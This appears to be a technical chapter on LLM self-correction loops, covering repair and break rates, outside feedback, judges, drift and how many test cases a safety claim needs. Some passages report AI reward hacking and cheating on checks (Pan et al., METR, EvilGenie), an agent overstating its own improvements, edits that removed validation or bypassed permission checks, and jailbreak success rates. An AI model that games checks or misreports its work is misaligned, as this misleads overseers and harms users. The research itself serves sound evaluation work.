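Suppose a model misses 10% of bad drafts and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, and that its rewrites fix 80% of bad drafts but spoil 30% of good ones. If it rewrites only the drafts it flags, each round repairs 72% of bad drafts and spoils 0.6% of good ones, and over many rounds the share of good drafts approaches 99.2%. If it rewrites every draft instead of stopping when it finds no fault, each round repairs 80% of bad drafts but spoils 30% of good ones, and the share approaches 73%.

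If a model revises its answer only after reporting an error, it can fix only the errors it notices. In Li's tests, GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10%, so under such a rule Claude could have repaired at most 10%. When told to check and correct its work, Claude repaired 29%, apparently by solving the problem again. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a tendency to call any solution wrong.

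### Why some tasks suit the loop

Self-correction works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, finding values that satisfy a formula like "(A or B) and (not A or C)" can require a very long search when there are many more variables, but anyone can check a proposed answer by substituting the values. A model that makes this check will keep right answers and detect wrong ones, which raises r and keeps b near zero. In Stav and colleagues' tests on such problems, known as SAT, no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

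The researchers also had two other language models rate each type of BBEH problem for how easily a solver could check the answer. Accuracy gains rose with this rating (a rank correlation of 0.65) and with how much reasoning the problem needed (0.54). The loop had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy on tasks such as recommending films, where there is little to check or work out.

On open-ended tasks, a model asked to reconsider may also change almost every answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A revision rate that high is a useful warning sign because it means the model is replacing good clues along with bad ones.

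A model may fail to check its answer even when checking is easy. In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers to make 24, and a solution takes seconds to verify. Yet Wan and colleagues found that one round of Self-Refine cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 85% to 52%, turning 45% of its right answers wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 17% to 34%, and o3-mini's stayed at 87% because exactly as many answers got worse as got better.

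Wan and colleagues' method, Self-Thought, replaces the critique with a description of the task. The model writes down the variables, constraints and type of problem, then solves the problem again using that description. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the Game of 24 rose from 39% to 88%, and only 5% of its correct answers became wrong. The average gain over five tasks was 24 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini but only 3 for DeepSeek-R1. These results suggest that critiquing the draft often made answers worse, though the gains may also come from the more detailed instructions.

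### Why strong models gain less

A strong model leaves fewer errors to repair. Gemini 3 Pro gained one point on BBEH multiple choice, even though it repaired a slightly larger share of its wrong answers than Haiku did and broke a far smaller share of its right ones. Stav and colleagues add that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning, before they give a first answer.

Li proposes as a further reason that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper. In a single attempt at correction, DeepSeek repaired 17% of its errors, GPT-3.5 repaired 27% and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 29%. DeepSeek had initially solved 94% of the problems, compared with 66% for GPT-3.5 and 70% for Claude 3 Haiku. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, which rechecking can catch, while most of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or faulty logic.

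The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired 5, so the gap could easily be chance. The models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so the classification seems to cover only some of its errors. Li also writes that telling a model where it had located its error hurt all three models. The results table shows this for GPT-3.5 and Claude, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8. All three models are old, and Gemini's results on BBEH are evidence against the idea.

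### Errors a model will fix only for someone else

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asked whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. Tsui put the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of the model's success rate on errors in its own reply to its success rate on errors in the user's message. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of the errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%.

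The average blind spot across 14 open models not specially trained in step-by-step reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The median example in ordinary fine-tuning sets contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the median example in two large sets made with reasoning models contains 30 to 170 such words.

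Chen, Su and Chiang (2026) found a similar effect by changing only the label that indicates who wrote the text. Rates of explicit correction changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. Presenting the text as a stored memory worked best in mathematics, and as a user's message in logic puzzles.

A developer can easily try this by sending the draft back to the model as someone else's work. But most of Tsui's errors were planted, and planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. If a model enters 50 mg because it misread a clinic note, it may well misread the note again, even when the entry is presented as someone else's.

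Other research has found that repeated questioning can itself do harm. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines such failures. Stav and colleagues, summarizing this research, list wavering between answers, sensitivity to prompt wording, and effects that resemble human cognitive biases.

### The rates belong to the whole set-up

Reitich's experiments show why it is unsafe to measure r and b once and treat them as properties of a model. For each of 500 arithmetic problems, Reitich gave one model another model's worked solution and had it solve the same problem. When Llama 3.2 received Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. When Mistral received Llama's, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones.

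Changing what the model is shown can matter just as much, even when the model, the task and the core instruction stay the same. Llama 3.2 wrote 357 programs that passed their tests, and Reitich then asked it to revise them. It broke 28 (7.8%) when shown only its own program, and 100 (28%) when also shown material from Mistral. In a system where 95% of programs already work, even the lower rate would break more programs than revision could fix.

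The rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Reitich measured them on arithmetic problems of mixed difficulty and used them to predict accuracy on sets with a single level of difficulty. Using separate rates for each level cut the average prediction error from 7.1 percentage points to 3.8. Features such as question length helped little on ordinary school maths problems, which carry no difficulty label. A developer should therefore record whether each output was good before and after revision, on the tasks the system will face, and measure again after any change to the prompt.

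### Self-correction as a control system

Liu and Meng describe the loop in control-engineering terms and point out that the same model is both the controller and the plant (the system being controlled). A thermostat works because its thermometer doesn't share the heater's faults, but a gap in a model's knowledge can spoil both its draft and its judgement of the draft.

In *CyberCorrect*, the target is an error-free answer, the sensor is an error detector, and the control signal is a prompt with repair instructions. The detector has no access to the right answer. It computes an error score s between 0 and 1 by combining three signs of error: disagreement among five fresh solutions, low stated confidence in any step, and any step that the model judges not to follow from the previous one.

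The prompt depends on the kind of error. The software prompts the model to redo a calculation if it suspects an arithmetic slip, or to supply the missing step if there is a gap in the logic. Three rules limit the damage from bad revisions. If the score s rises by more than 0.1, the software returns to the previous version. If the answer flips back to what it was two rounds earlier, the software picks the version with the lowest score. The loop ends when s changes by less than 0.05 or after three rounds.

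On 440 reasoning tasks that its developers built with GPT-4, the system raised GPT-4's accuracy from 58.4% to 79.8%, while the best competing method reached 73.6%. Most of the gain came in the first round. Accuracy was 73.4% with a limit of one round, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four. Removing the ability to return to an earlier version lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

Keeping old versions is a good idea for any correction loop, but the control terms overstate what the system does. If the detector's score s stays at 0.64 for two rounds, the software treats the answer as converged and returns it, even though that score still marks it as badly wrong. The "overshoot rate" of 8.2% measures how often s rose, not how often a right answer became wrong.

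### Training a model to revise

Training can change r and b, which prompting leaves as they are. The obvious approach is to train the model to imitate good corrections of wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe in 2024 to address two failures of this approach. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes them as distribution shift, where the training examples don't match the mistakes the model now makes, and behaviour collapse, where the model learns to make only minor edits.

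SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes its own reimplementation of the method. The model answers, is told there might be an error, and answers again. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1. In the first stage, only the second answer counts, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. In the second stage, both answers count, and the second also earns a bonus of 10 × (r_2 − r_1), where r_1 and r_2 are the rewards for the two answers.

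In the second stage, a repair therefore earns 11 points in total (0 + 1 + 10), two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn 0, and a break loses 9 points (1 + 0 − 10). Training with these rewards should push r up and b down. The bonus applies only to the second answer, because a model that got credit for the total could gain points by answering wrongly at first.

Later methods train self-correction in different ways. According to *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), SuperCorrect learns from a teacher model's corrections, S3C-Math inserts wrong steps into correct solutions and trains the model to fix them immediately, and SPOC alternates between solving and verifying. S²R first fine-tunes the model, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to check its own work. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*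 (2026) credits S²R with showing that reinforcement learning is what makes self-correction usable. Tsui's results complicate this claim, because ordinary fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors shrank the blind spot by 76%, although this was measured on planted errors. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) extends such training to models that turn pictures of charts into code.

How well self-correction works seems to depend heavily on the model. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran SCoRe on two models and ten sets of tasks. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 60.9 to 64.0, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 55.9 to 48.2. The researchers have a competing method, so their reruns may not show SCoRe at its best.

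PASR trains a model to revise its reasoning while it writes. It compares each answer with several that the model wrote without revising. The reward is 1 if revision clearly improved the answer and −1 if it clearly made it worse. If revision made no real difference, the reward is −0.5, to discourage needless edits. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose to 61.7 with this training. Prompting the untrained model to revise in the same way lowered its average to 40.2, so the gain evidently came from the training. Self-Refine with access to the right answers scored slightly higher, at 62.3.

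### Asking whether the text is harmful

When the same loop is used for safety, the model judges whether its draft is harmful instead of whether it is right. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) describes a method called Progressive Self-Reflection that does this during generation. Every 32 tokens, the software adds a sentence that begins "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful" and compares the probabilities the model gives to the two words. If "harmful" is more probable, the software rewinds to the last checkpoint that passed and tries again, or returns a safe reply. Otherwise, it deletes the added sentence and the model continues.

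On one set of harmful requests, a single check cut the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies that were unsafe from 77% to 11%, and checking until the end of the reply cut it to 6%. Scores on summaries, mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. The next table shows how often several types of disguised request still succeeded.

| Type of attack | Llama: no checks | Llama: one check | Llama: checks to the end | Qwen2.5-7B: no checks | Qwen2.5-7B: checks to the end |
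|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved fluent prompts (AutoDAN) | 73% | 4% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Optimised strings of tokens (GCG) | 74% | 34% | 16% | 43% | 3% |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | 29% | 27% | 18% | 37% | 20% |
| Requests disguised as code | 96% | 92% | 61% | 93% | 30% |
| Word games | 89% | 85% | 46% | 96% | 85% |

More checks generally lowered the attacks' success rate, but they gave weak protection when a request's disguise also affected the output. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can catch only what the model identifies as harmful. They write in their summary that eight checks brought the success rate of every attack on Llama below 30%, but their results show 71% for requests disguised as code.

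A separate checker can fail on different requests than self-checks do. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, 31% of the code-disguised attacks still succeeded when self-checks continued to the end of the reply. PromptGuard, a small classifier that reads the user's prompt, stopped all of them. But it barely reduced harmful replies to several sets of plain requests, where the self-checks did better, so using both would be sensible. None of these attacks was designed to defeat the self-check, and the ordinary tasks were too innocent to show how often the self-check would block a harmless question about poisons or locks.

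The checks also take time. Phan and colleagues trained a small network to predict how many checks a request needs. In one test on Llama, 8% of attacks succeeded with this network, compared with 10% with a single check on every reply. Processing a set of harmless summaries on Llama took about 4,000 seconds with the network and 4,822 seconds with the single check.

### What a high safety target demands

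The two-rate model shows how good a self-correction loop would have to be. Suppose a developer wants 99.9% of outputs to stay within a bound, and each round repairs 70% of the bad ones. Rearranging the formula for the limit gives

b = r·(1 − A*)/A* = 0.7 × 0.001/0.999 ≈ 0.0007.

For the loop to approach 99.9% as the number of rounds grows, each round can therefore break at most about one good output in 1,430. Reaching 99.9% from 95% in four rounds would require a break rate, b, of about 0.0004.

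Measured break rates are mostly much higher. A summary of Liu and Meng's work under another title, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), gives about 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, which gained 0.6 percentage points from self-correction. At that break rate, with r = 0.7, the limit would be 99.7%. Proving a low enough rate also takes a lot of work, since a developer would have to revise about 4,300 good outputs without spoiling one to show with 95% confidence that b is below 0.0007.

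These break rates come from questions with right answers. For safety, b could be lower, because a model checking a safe reply for harm may be less likely to make it harmful than a model rechecking a right answer is to make it wrong. But that depends on what counts as a good reply. If a good reply only has to be harmless, a loop that turns every reply into a refusal has a perfect repair rate and never breaks anything, but if it must also be useful, every needless refusal counts as a break.

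Like a separate checker, the model can also miss harmful drafts more often on particular prompts, which lowers the ceiling further. If 1% of requests lead to harmful drafts that the model always judges harmless, the loop can give safe responses to at most 99% of requests, even if it repairs every other bad draft and never spoils a good one.

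## Correcting with outside feedback, and what goes wrong over many rounds

A model that has misread a clinic note may misread it again when it checks its own entry, but outside feedback can supply the information it missed. Suppose a child weighs 20 kg, the drug's label allows 0.25 mg per kilogram, and the model has entered 50 mg. A script that looks up the weight and the label's limit can return "maximum for this patient: 5 mg", which rules out 50 mg however the model reads the note.

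A critique from another model call isn't always outside feedback. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that when the call works from the same record, its critique only adds another inference from information the loop already had. Jarmak would allow another attempt only when a tool or an observation has produced new evidence.

### How much it helps to know what is wrong

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared revision with and without feedback on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. GPT-4.1 marked each answer against the problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passed only if it met every item. Models gave a first answer and could revise it up to four times. In one condition they revised without guidance and could decide when to stop. In the other, they received a list of the checklist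 items they had missed.

| Model | First answer | Alone, round 5 | Told what was missing, round 3 | Told what was missing, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 87.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 73.9% | 79.0% |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | 18.7% | 92.2% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 94.3% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 21.2% | 30.1% |

Gemini's 31.3% was the best score any of the 34 models reached alone. All 34 date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well do better. A good first answer didn't guarantee good use of feedback, since GPT-5 started well ahead of o3-mini but finished 19 points behind it.

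Another experiment suggests that the models failed mostly at identifying what to fix, rather than at fixing it. When given the complete checklist without being told which items they had missed, Gemini reached 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 4.6% to 48.2%. When the software disclosed only half of the items, models addressed those but still did poorly on the rest.

These results are an upper limit on what feedback can do, because the feedback came from the grading checklist. A user who could list everything missing from an answer would nearly have the answer already. The scores may also be slightly too high. Experts reviewed 854 checklist items and considered 96% appropriate. If the unsuitable items were spread at random, about a third of the checklists would contain at least one. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied every item on 98.4% of the problems, so the feedback probably led it to satisfy unsuitable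 items as well as good ones.

### Where the feedback can come from

Feedback usually comes from one of four sources. A schema validator checks an output against a formal description of its fields. A compiler reports errors that prevent it from translating a program. Unit tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages. In the table's compiler and unit test examples, the model is writing a program to calculate doses.

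| Source | Possible feedback | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validator | "500 is above the maximum of 50" | A wrong dose within the range |
| Compiler | "weight_kg is not defined" | A wrong formula |
| Unit test | "20 kg: expected 5, got 50" | Any case without a test |
| Retrieval | The label's line on dose per kilogram | Whether the label fits this patient |

The validator's message can do harm, because the smallest change that satisfies it is to replace 500 with 50, which passes but may still be wrong. A better message would reject the value without giving the limit and ask the model to reread the note. A token mask already prevents violations of a simple range, so a validator is most useful for rules the mask doesn't cover.

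A failing test can correct a mistaken belief. In Jarmak's example, a coding agent decides that a program should discard empty fields in its input. Rereading the request may only confirm this belief, but a test that requires an empty field to keep its position contradicts it. The test doesn't show where in the code the fault lies, so the agent still has to find it.

Retrieval supplies facts without showing whether the draft is correct, so the model must compare the retrieved passage with its draft. An outdated drug label will push the model towards replacing a correct dose with a wrong one.

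When no program can test a bound, developers can train a reward model, a network that scores answers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that these networks need no answer key when they score and can judge each step of a solution. But many become unreliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the answers changes, and their accuracy on standard tests may not predict how well they pick answers in use. A revision loop may make them even less reliable, because each round can move the text further from their training data.

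### Rules for running the loop

Jarmak's August 2026 report gives rules for how a coding agent should use outside feedback. It describes its evidence on this subject as thin, so most of the rules rest on engineering judgement.

The loop should use only feedback that the finished product will also have. Suppose a developer evaluates an agent on tasks with public and hidden tests, and gives it the error messages from both. The measured success rate then won't reflect what users get, because in real work nobody has written the hidden tests. RefineBench's guided condition has the same limitation. Developers can use hidden tests to compute the final score, but the agent shouldn't see the error messages from those tests.

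The software should also work out what failed, and ask for a revision only if the fault is in the draft. If a package server is down, the agent may rewrite code that was working. If the expected value in a test is wrong, each revision can move further from correct behaviour while the loop appears to converge.

A reported success needs checking too. A test program that finds no tests to run can finish without an error, and so can a report generator that writes an empty file. Jarmak recommends confirming that the expected number of tests ran and that the required files contain data. Every revision should start in a clean workspace and go through all the checks again, because approving one version doesn't show that the next is acceptable.

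The model should receive the failed check, the command that ran and the relevant part of the error message. Jarmak prefers to select that part by fixed rules, because a second model that summarises the errors may leave out the one that contradicts its diagnosis. The loop needs a limit on attempts, even if each produces a new error, and should stop early when the same failure keeps coming back.

Jarmak gives one reason not to let the agent decide when it has finished. In Mehta's (2026) analysis of 1,750 attempts at 50 coding tasks, one of the four models submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks. Most of the models also changed code that was already correct.

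### A check that covers only part of the bound

Damage that a loop's check doesn't cover can build up even though every accepted version passes. Suppose each revision has a 3% chance of breaking something the tests don't cover. The tests never reject such a revision, so the chance of at least one hidden fault after ten rounds is 26% (1 − 0.97^10). *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI-written code, warns that code can score better on tests that only run it while becoming more vulnerable.

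In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults by having models revise 24 short programs for ten rounds, asking them to add features, make the code faster or more secure, or simply improve it. A static analyser, which scans code for known patterns of weakness without running it, counted the serious flaws. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed the code for security weaknesses that the scanner can't recognise, and its findings never went back into the loop. The table shows how many of GPT-5-Nano's revision series ended with more problems than they started with.

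| Condition for accepting a revision | More serious flaws (scanner) | More hidden weaknesses (reviewer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| No new flaws in the scan | 0% | 20.8% |
| All tests pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Tests and scan | 0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

The zeros in the scanner column were guaranteed, because the loop rejected any revision that would have raised the count. The reviewer's column is more informative. In one case, a model asked to simplify a program deleted the function that validated user input. The revision passed because the remaining code contained no pattern the scanner recognises. In another, a model asked for an administrator shortcut added a path around the permission check.

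Chen and colleagues conclude that scanning made the hidden decline worse, perhaps because the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes. The evidence for this is weak. If each percentage covers 96 series, the comparison is 20 against 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model also changed slightly fewer lines in total with the scan than without it, which contradicts the explanation. The safer conclusion is that the scan removed the flaws it could detect and did not protect against the others.

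Their own method adds a list of protected elements, such as validation functions and permission checks, that the software extracts from the code. A revision must pass the tests, add no flaws the scanner detects, stay within a size limit and keep every critical element on the list. If repeated attempts fail, the software returns to the last accepted version. This cut the hidden decline to 2.1%, but the loop completed only 77% of the requested revisions, compared with 100% when it accepted every revision.

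The faults described so far were accidents, but a capable model can also cheat by passing a check without doing the task. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded them. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The evaluation tested ability and did not involve a revision loop, but it shows how much a score can depend on how cheating is counted. A loop that returns the result of each check also gives the model repeated chances to learn what the check accepts.

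A growing gap between results on the check inside the loop and results on a check the loop never uses is a warning sign. SpecBench (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, measures this gap by comparing visible tests with held-out ones. According to the summary in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), the gap grew steeply with task length. Held-out tests aren't always necessary, though. In EvilGenie (2025), another benchmark the paper summarises, they added little where a model reading the code could already recognise the cheating.

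A held-out check loses its value if its results start to guide the loop, so developers should run it rarely, hide its messages from the model, and replace it once they have used it to choose among many versions.

### A judge that shares the author's blind spots

A language model often does the checking when the output is an essay or a page of advice. Two early studies from 2024 showed how revising text to satisfy such a judge can go wrong.

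Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one model play both author and judge. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay. Human readers with a background in the humanities scored every version using the same instructions as the judge. Three readers scored each version, and none saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

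With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The human scores for depth, detail and style stopped improving or fell after the first revision. This is reward hacking, in which a process raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The model had not been trained to do this, and its weights did not change during the revisions.

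Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score the essays one at a time, without the earlier drafts and comments, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the scores from the judge in the loop and the human scores was clear when author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, but was no longer statistically significant when they were given different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But the judge without the history was also the same model, so the shared history seems to matter more than the shared weights.

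The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the human readers did find that its later essays improved. The study used only 23 starting essays and two old models, so it can't show how large the problem is today.

The other 2024 study, by a different group whose lead author is also named Pan, examined side effects. Pan and colleagues report that when a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging to an audience of simulated people, the tweets also became more toxic. The score may have risen because the tweets really were more engaging, but it didn't account for toxicity. A better judge of engagement would therefore not have prevented the harm, and the loop needed a second check for toxicity.

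More recently, Park and Choi tested whether a stronger judge solves the problem. An AI agent repeatedly edited the sign-up pages of a web app to attract more users, and a program simulated visitors and counted their sign-ups. The agent had no access to this program. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change: the agent's own judgment, the judgment of a stronger model that read the files and the list of changes, and the simulated sign-up count.

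The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 rounds, although sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. When the loop relied on the agent's own judgment, it therefore kept every change, and later changes left the result 19% below the best it had reached. The stronger model did little better as a judge. Of the changes it accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where anyone could verify success from the files alone, the same judge accepted no failures.

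Park and Choi conclude that a judge needs access to the outcome and that more intelligence cannot replace that access. This is plausible, but the experiment's design partly guarantees this result. The simulated visitors follow a formula based on page size, text length, the number of steps and whether the page has a clear sign-up button. No judge, however capable, could know the formula's weights from reading the files. The study is also a small pilot by two independent researchers.

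Scores that climb every round are a warning sign, as is a judge that accepts nearly everything. The simplest test is to show the latest version to a fresh copy of the judge that has seen none of the earlier rounds, and compare the scores. A judge from another model family may miss different problems, and a small sample of human ratings shows whether either judge can be trusted. If the bound concerns something outside the text, such as whether a patient received the right dose, the loop needs a measurement of it.

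### Drift with no check at all

In many revision loops, a user keeps asking for improvements to the latest answer and nothing checks the results. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, studied how this affects program security. They took ten C and Java programs in which scanners and experts had found no flaws, and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times under each of four kinds of request. Scanners and human reviewers then examined all 400 revised programs, but GPT-4o never received their findings.

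Programs averaged 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. The study's headline figure is a 37.6% increase in critical flaws after five rounds, which must be measured from an early revision because the original programs had no known flaws.

| Request | Flaws found | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
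| "Improve this code" | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

In one series, the damage built up through changes that could each pass for an optimisation. After a request for speed, the model removed a check on input size in the first round. By the fifth round it had added shared storage that fails when two processes run at once, and by the tenth it had added complex memory operations that risked overwriting other data.

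The model introduced flaws even when asked to improve security, often in encryption code, where it replaced standard library functions with its own. Only 27% of the rounds with such requests left the program more secure, and most of those were among the first three. Longer and more complicated programs had more flaws, so some of the increase reflects added code. But flaws still increased over the rounds after Shukla and colleagues adjusted for complexity.

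Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026. With GPT-4o and no check, 43.7% of the series ended with more flaws than they began with, counting flaws of any severity. They then tested three other models, also without a check, and counted only serious flaws. These increased in 10.5% of the series for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The average number of serious flaws per program rose by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano, hardly changed for Claude and fell by 0.13 for DeepSeek.

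They also report that a reviewing model found more reliability problems in about half of the series. Those figures deserve little weight because they are inconsistent. Claude's overall share, 52.5%, is lower than its share in either of the two programming languages that make up the total.

Ordinary prose drifts in a different way. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, the study of repeated paraphrasing, found that the cycles usually had two steps, so that each version resembled the one from two rounds before. The paper measures this with

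τ = 1 − average of d(T_i, T_(i−2)),

where T_i is the text after round i and d is the edit distance as a share of the text's length. A perfect two-step cycle has τ = 1. For English sentences, τ ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.81 for GPT-4o and higher for some Qwen models. Polishing paragraphs gave 0.86, and translating them back and forth gave 0.87.

Switching at random between four prompts didn't break the cycle. Alternating between four models didn't either, so using a different model doesn't by itself add outside information. The models also became more confident over the rounds, and their alternative phrasings became more alike, so rising confidence isn't evidence that the text is improving.

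The usual stopping rule ends the loop when a draft matches the one before, so it never stops a loop that alternates between two drafts. The software should also compare each draft with the one from two rounds earlier. A more serious risk is a small change of meaning that later rounds preserve. Suppose a loop rewriting a patient leaflet changes "one tablet twice a day" to "two tablets a day". The new wording looks like a fair paraphrase, but some patients will take both tablets at once. The next round starts from the new wording, so it cannot recover the original instruction.

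To detect drift, the software should compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor. In code, a rapid rise in length or complexity is a useful warning sign. The simplest remedy is to limit the number of rounds. Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three in a row before a person reviews the code. Their data support a low limit but not three specifically, because they did not test different limits and found no significant difference between neighbouring rounds.

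### Keeping the best version

A loop that returns its last version can discard a better earlier draft. Saving every version and returning the best is safer. In Park and Choi's experiment, the loop that kept a change only if sign-ups rose retained the best version automatically, since a failed edit left the previous page in place.

That loop also showed that detailed feedback isn't always necessary. The average result was 110 sign-ups when the agent learned only whether its change had been kept, and 113 when it also received the numbers. The gain came mainly from discarding bad edits. RefineBench suggests the opposite because its models had to find out what was missing, and selecting among incomplete answers wouldn't have supplied it. Feedback is most useful when the model doesn't know what to change, and selection when it can produce good changes but can't recognise them.

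The developer needs a trusted measure to choose the best version. If the judge misses the same errors as the model that wrote the text, picking the version with the highest score will select the one whose score is most inflated. In the essay experiment, that would often have been a late draft that human readers liked less. When several versions pass every check, the earliest is usually the safest choice because it has had the fewest chances to drift.

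The final test must be separate from the check that chooses among versions. As with resampling, more versions mean more chances for a bad one to pass that check. A final test that runs once, on the chosen version alone, avoids this problem if its errors are independent of the first check's. If the chosen version fails, the software should refuse or hand the case to a person, because trying the next-best version would turn the final test into another round of selection.

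## Testing whether a control holds

A final check can catch one bad output, but it doesn't show how often the whole system lets one through. Finding that out takes a planned test:

1. State the claim and its unit: violations per token, per response or per session.
2. Choose the inputs and decide how many to run.
3. Choose a grader, meaning the person or program that decides whether an output violates the bound, and measure its errors.
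4. Run the same inputs with the control on and off.
5. Report violations, over-refusal, task performance and delay together.

### What the claim covers

A violation rate that looks negligible per token can become serious over a whole session. If each token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a violation, a 500-token response has a 0.05% chance of containing a violation, and a session of 20 such responses has a 1% chance.

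If each response violates the bound with probability p, the chance of at least one violation in N responses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a violation rate of 0.1%, that chance is 63% over 1,000 responses. Keeping it below 5% would require a rate of about 0.005% or lower. The formula assumes that violations are independent. If they cluster on a few prompts, fewer batches of 1,000 responses contain a violation, but those batches contain several.

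It can be unclear whether a published failure rate counts prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a test of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the rate per response can't be calculated exactly because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

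### How many clean cases a claim needs

Suppose a test finds no violations in n independent cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% confidence limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Finding no violations in 80 cases supports only the claim that the violation rate is below 3.7%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean cases, or about 4,740 cases if one violation turns up. Showing that it is below 0.005% takes roughly 60,000 clean cases. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower limit on the rate stays at zero however many clean cases there are. A clean test therefore can't distinguish a very rare violation from an impossible one.

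A benchmark of a few hundred prompts can rule out common failures but not rare ones. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing a test of that size without a violation. At a true rate of 1%, the chance is 0.5%.

Kaur also argues that no feasible benchmark can certify safety for harms rarer than about 0.0014%. Even 100,000 trials without a harmful output would only halve the odds that the model's rate of harm is 0.0014% rather than 0.0007%. The arithmetic is right, but the limit of 100,000 trials is a judgement about cost and will rise as automated testing gets cheaper.

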